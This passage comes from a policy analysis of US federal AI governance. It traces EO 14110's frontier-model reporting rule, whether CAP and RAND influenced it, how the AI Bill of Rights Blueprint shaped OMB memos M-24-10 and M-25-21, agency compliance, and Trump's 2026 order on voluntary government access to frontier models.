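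Few if any companies had a finished model above the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that no model had yet reached the threshold and that OpenAI's GPT-4 was just below it. The Center for American Progress thought that the statute firmly supported the rule and that the president could have gone further, for example by demanding information about models already on the market.

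The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. It required Commerce to propose regulations that would make those companies report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for American developers, so he did not have to describe a domestic laboratory as a foreign threat.

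None of this answers the question Conner had wanted the National Security Council to study, which was how a president could stop a dangerous American system. Commerce could learn from a company's report that a model had failed its safety tests, but section 4.2 gave it no power to delay the model's release. The order did direct the Department of Homeland Security to assess which kinds of model might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and how the government should oversee them. That covers one type of catastrophe, but not the "runaway" system in Conner's example. The order also left the testing to the companies. A later order, EO 14409, set up a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

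Much of the rest of EO 14110 covers subjects Conner didn't raise. It includes measures to speed up visas for AI specialists, screen orders for synthetic genes, and label AI-generated content. It also launched a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power, data and models.

### Did the report cause the overlap?

On the day Biden signed the order, the Center for American Progress (CAP) said in a statement that the order included "many of the principles" it had been calling for since April, among them an all-of-government approach that incorporated the framework of the AI Bill of Rights. The comparison is fair, but CAP did not say that the White House had worked from its report.

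In the same statement, Nelson praised the order for ensuring, through watermarks and similar methods, that consumers know when AI is in use. That was too generous, because Section 4.5 calls for a report on such methods and then for guidance on labelling the government's own content, but does not require companies to use watermarks.

CAP had access to the White House. Nelson had ties to OSTP, and CAP staff, including Conner, sent the office their recommendations for executive action when it asked the public for ideas on a national AI strategy, though anyone could respond. This access made influence possible but doesn't show that it happened. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, an article about a different think tank, cautions that officials' ties to such a body do not mean it was dictating their opinions. The same caution applies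 to a former official who moves to a think tank and keeps her contacts.

The OMB guidance through which the Blueprint entered the order was probably planned before Conner's report came out. On 4 May 2023, nine days after the report, the White House announced that OMB would issue guidance on the government's use of AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023). Nine days is very little time for a think tank's report to produce a new government policy, and the White House had already promised policies on this subject when it launched the Blueprint. CAP could still have influenced the guidance's contents or helped persuade Biden to back it with an executive order.

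Much of the resemblance also has a common source. Conner took his central demand from a White House document, and the White House order unsurprisingly drew on the same one. Congress's Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 had also already dealt with agencies' inventories of AI uses and their contracts for AI, and the order cites it for both.

Other groups wanted similar policies. The National AI Advisory Committee had recommended that agencies use the AI RMF, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in April 2023 that implementing and enforcing the Blueprint's principles was "urgently needed". By August, according to the Center for American Progress (2023), numerous civil, technology and human rights organisations had endorsed its main proposals. A broad campaign may well have influenced the White House, but its breadth makes CAP's contribution hard to isolate.

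There is more direct evidence that another organisation, the RAND Corporation, influenced at least section 4 of the order. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that runs four federally funded research centres. According to a September letter from the Republican side of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. According to the same letter, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had openly acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, while a RAND spokesperson later said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

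The letter is a hostile source. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote it to Matheny. He portrays the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans and stresses RAND's links to AI companies and their donors. But anyone can check his claim that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress.

The official was Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony he gave to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed. He wanted owners of large clusters to report them, and the order requires this. On most other points the order is weaker than his advice:

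- Alstott wanted developers of the most powerful models to be required to keep them secure. The order requires them to describe their security.
- He wanted independent assessments, with unsafe models held back from release. The order requires companies to submit their own test results.
- He proposed a safe harbour in which companies and government could share safety problems. The order has no general one.
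- He wanted gene-synthesis companies to verify their customers and screen what they make. The order encourages screening and makes it a condition of federal funding for life-science research.

Cruz's claim is therefore exaggerated, but Alstott's testimony did suggest 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold for his security rules, and the order uses the same number for its reporting requirement. This match is better evidence of a connection than a shared concern would be, and Conner's report has no threshold. But the match doesn't prove who borrowed from whom. Alstott had worked at both OSTP and the National Security Council, and he and the White House could have taken the figure from the same researchers.

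Something similar may be true of hardware tracking, the one subject on which the order went further than Conner had asked. Conner credited that idea partly to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND $16 million in 2023, according to Cruz's letter. The idea was probably circulating among a fairly small group of people, and CAP and RAND could both have picked it up there. However, RAND acknowledged a role in the order, while CAP did not claim one in its statement of 30 October.

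## Did the Blueprint become binding on federal agencies, and did the rules last?

In March 2024 OMB required federal agencies to adopt many of the Blueprint's safeguards. Most of these requirements remained after President Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025. But agencies no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, or let them choose a human instead.

### The argument over a binding Blueprint

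On 3 August 2023, while the White House was drafting the order, the Center for American Progress and eight other groups, including the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Biden. They asked him to use the order to make the Blueprint binding on agencies, contractors and grantees, and to stop agencies and contractors from using systems that did not comply. Agencies would have 90 days from the order to submit plans and a year to carry them out, a more realistic timetable than the one Conner proposed in April.

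The groups also asked for more than Conner had. They wanted state and local bodies, including police forces, to be required to follow the Blueprint when they bought automated systems with federal grants. They wanted no exemptions within the federal government, including for law enforcement and the national security agencies.

OMB was already preparing guidance on agencies' use of AI, but the groups did not think it would be enough. They wanted the president to bind agencies by order and OMB to explain how to comply. They also argued, correctly, that following the AI RMF was no substitute for following the Blueprint. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an organisation willing to accept high risks could follow it and do very little.

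More than two dozen Democrats in Congress made a similar request on 12 October. According to Orrick's *Congressional Democrats urge White House to make AI principles mandatory* (2023), they wanted the order to bind the government and anyone who received federal funds.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told Axios that the requirements would be overly burdensome, and difficult to enforce without guidance on implementation. Jordan Crenshaw, a senior vice president there, said a binding Blueprint "would not be helpful to U.S. competitiveness" and would contradict the White House's assurance at the launch that the document would not be binding.

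The Chamber had a point about guidance, but the groups had asked for detailed guidance too. The complaint about a broken assurance is weaker, because OSTP had described the Blueprint's legal status as it stood in 2022, and the same day the White House had promised new policies on the government's own AI. A contractor who had relied on the assurance might still feel misled, but an agency would have little reason to complain, since the president can give it new instructions at any time.

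Other critics, Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, complained to OSTP in January 2023 that the Blueprint and the AI RMF sent "conflicting messages", particularly over how they defined AI. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, replied that the Blueprint does not define AI because it covers the broader set of "automated systems". She added that both documents protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluate a system, according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. Her answer resolves the contradiction, but an agency that had to obey the Blueprint would still need to know which of its thousands of spreadsheets and scoring rules counted as automated systems.

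Some evidence suggests that voluntary principles were not working. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence in its first year. Only five departments mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve did work that fitted at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or had another cause. The Treasury, for example, appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 under its plan to comply with Trump's Executive Order 13960.

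Lage and colleagues did not interview officials and acknowledge that the Blueprint may have had effects departments never recorded. Still, their findings support the groups' main argument, because departments responded to orders and had little reason to respond to a white paper.

### What OMB required in 2024

OMB published a draft of memorandum M-24-10 two days after Biden signed EO 14110 and received just over 200 written comments, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is dated 28 March.

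OMB's minimum practices apply when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Those rights include civil rights, privacy and access to government services. OMB also listed uses that it presumed to qualify. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could determine after a documented risk assessment that a listed system did not qualify.

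OMB used a definition of AI that Congress had already written. It covers very simple statistical models but not software that only follows rules written by people, so M-24-10 is narrower than the Blueprint. For example, a benefits office's scoring formula would be covered if a computer had learned it from data, but not if officials had written it by hand.

In another respect, M-24-10 is broader than EO 14110, because it binds independent regulatory agencies in their own use of AI. OMB could include them because it was also acting under the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which both define "agency" more broadly than Biden's order did.

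The groups got only part of the coverage they had asked for. M-24-10 applies to federal police, with exceptions for matters such as active investigations. It does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. Agencies do not have to impose the practices on grantees. Contractors are affected only when they supply or run AI for an agency, so the rules do not cover a cleaning company's own hiring software. A September 2024 memo directed agencies to make sure that the AI they bought from contractors complied.

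M-24-10 is most demanding on the Blueprint's first principle, that systems should be safe and effective. Before using a covered system, an agency had to:

- write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the risks and the quality of the data
- test the system in conditions as close as possible to those of real use
- have the results reviewed by someone who had not helped to develop it

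The agency then had to monitor the system and review it at least once a year. A veterans' hospital could not have installed the sepsis model described in the Blueprint based only on the designer's claims. Friedler and Selbst show that some sentences on testing are almost the same in the Blueprint and M-24-10. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she has an interest in finding a connection, but the shared wording is easy to check.

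Agencies had to test whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to correct disparities that were unlawful, harmful or inequitable. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system to make decisions.

Privacy is the largest gap. OMB left it to existing policies and did not adopt the Blueprint's limits on data collection. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary. They also suggest that OMB's structure contributed, because one office handled privacy and another wrote the memo.

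The rules on notice were fairly strong. An agency had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and how to contact the agency and appeal. It had to explain the decision only where another rule already required it. People could also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, and could opt out of the AI in advance, "where practicable". OMB went further than Biden's EO 14110 by including an opt-out, which was not among the order's six practices. But agencies did not have to offer an opt-out for systems used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime.

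Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a particular use. A chief AI officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers where the law allowed.

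The Blueprint itself never became binding on agencies. OMB's memo M-24-10 only encourages them to consult it for additional good practices, though OMB largely derived the memo's binding rules from the Blueprint. Like most such memos, M-24-10 gave the public no enforceable rights.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, another order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. The memo did not lapse with Biden's order, because Congress had twice told OMB to issue guidance of this kind. That made the guidance harder to remove than the order, although in August 2023 the groups had considered OMB guidance inadequate without an executive order behind it.

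M-24-10 stayed in force for four months after its compliance deadline, until OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

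The new memo keeps much of the old one. OMB merged the two categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, into a single "high-impact" category that covers mostly the same systems. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and a public inventory of their AI uses. They must test high-impact systems, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who use them and provide human oversight. People must have access to human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that does not follow the minimum practices for a system must stop using it. A companion memo, M-25-22, requires contracts for high-impact AI to comply with the same practices.

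Friedler and Selbst find this continuity more striking than the changes. They attribute it partly to staff who had served in more than one administration, but mainly to the government's need for a document that turns general principles into instructions. The statutes seem at least as important, because they required OMB to have guidance that drew on principles Trump had issued in 2020.

OMB mostly cut protections that individuals would notice. It removed the duty to notify people of adverse decisions made with AI, the right to opt out, and the words "equity" and "bias". Agencies must look for effects that may break civil rights law, but they no longer have to compare a system's performance across groups or correct disparities that are harmful but legal. Three weeks later, Trump signed an order rejecting disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its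 effects, whatever its purpose. Friedler and Selbst consider this theory much more important for algorithms than the law on deliberate discrimination, so a duty limited to unlawful discrimination covers less than it appears to.

M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, and OMB may have cut some wording because it was repetitive, not to change policy. Repetition does not explain the removal of the provisions on notice and opt-outs, which had their own headings in M-24-10 and have no equivalent among the minimum practices in M-25-21.

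M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. When possible, agencies must notify the people affected and let them opt in or out. People may lose that choice once the agency adopts the system permanently.

### An invented example: a flagged disability claim

An example shows how the three sets of rules differ. Suppose a federal agency pays a contractor for a machine-learning tool that flags disability claims as possible fraud. The tool flags one woman's claim, and an official stops her payments because of the flag.

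| | Conner's proposal | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool covered? | Yes | Yes, because the flag is a principal basis for the decision | Yes, for the same reason |
| What checks come first? | An AI RMF assessment, with a published summary | Impact assessment, realistic testing and independent review | Much the same, unless the tool is a pilot |
| What about bias? | The agency must protect people from algorithmic discrimination | The agency compares performance across groups | The agency looks for possible violations of civil rights law |
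| Must the agency tell her about the AI? | Yes, and explain the result | Yes, though it may delay this during an investigation | No |
| Can she opt out? | Where appropriate | No, if the tool is used solely against fraud | No |
| Can a human reconsider? | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |

Conner's proposal promises her the most, but each agency would have written its own plan for applying the Blueprint. Agencies would probably not let people opt out of fraud detection, so the difference on that point is likely small. Notice matters more, because under M-25-21 she would presumably learn that her payments had stopped and could appeal, but she might not know that there was software whose accuracy she should question.

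Now suppose the official responds to the flag by ordering a medical examination, then stops the payments because of the doctor's findings. The agency could argue that the flag was no longer a principal basis for the decision. If so, neither memo's minimum practices would apply. Yet if the tool wrongly flagged older claimants twice as often as younger ones, older claimants would still face more examinations and delays. The Blueprint has no "principal basis" test, so it would cover the tool either way.

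In M-25-21, OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. A system can qualify even if a human oversees it. But an agency official can decide that a particular tool does not meet the definition, as long as they document the decision and notify the chief AI officer.

### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following M-25-21's minimum practices, 16 months after the deadline in M-24-10. The inventories give some idea of the size of the task, with agencies reporting more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, according to Friedler and Selbst. For the 2025 inventories, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to list every high-impact use individually. An inventory entry shows that an agency has acknowledged a system, but it is weak evidence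 that anyone has tested it properly.

The rules' effect depends heavily on which systems agencies classify as high-impact, the category that needs closer risk management. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But M-25-21 lists hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible if the software only assists a person who makes an independent judgement, but a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the ones that the software ranks highest.

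OPM's earlier policy sounded stricter. In its plan to comply with M-24-10, OPM (2024) promised to assess the effects of AI products on rights and safety before full use and every year afterwards.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, also posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) that autumn. Two years later, its inspector general found that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had given large agencies 90 days to convene such a board, so the SBA appears to have missed that deadline by more than a year.

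The Defense Department does not have to publish an individual inventory, but its officials told congressional auditors that it had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. The Government Accountability Office's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the office in charge of the department's responsible AI policy had problems with collaboration and staffing. That policy is separate from M-25-21, but both need people with the time and expertise to do the checking.

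Complexity may be another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors struggled to combine AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules, especially in working out when to do a risk assessment. It later described M-25-21 as more flexible and agency-driven than its predecessor. Flexibility makes it easier to fit the rules to a particular purchase, but also easier for an agency to decide that they do not apply.

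### Frontier models: from compulsory reports to voluntary access

The rules for the most powerful models did not survive in the same way. EO 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of these models, and Trump ended that directive when he revoked the order. Congress had required OMB to write guidance for agencies, but it had not required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers.

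On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI and cybersecurity. It sets up a classified process, led by national security agencies, to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the order requires no licence or safety tests and gives the government no veto over a release.

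Biden required companies to report on their own models. Trump's order lets officials examine the models themselves, which could tell them more than a company's summary would, but only if the company agrees. The order is mainly about cyberattacks, whereas Biden's reporting rules also covered biological weapons and loss of human control. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also criticised the lack of guidance on what officials should do about any threat they found.

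According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), neither president's order gave the government power to block a dangerous model, but three major proposals in Congress would. None of them had become law by 4 December.
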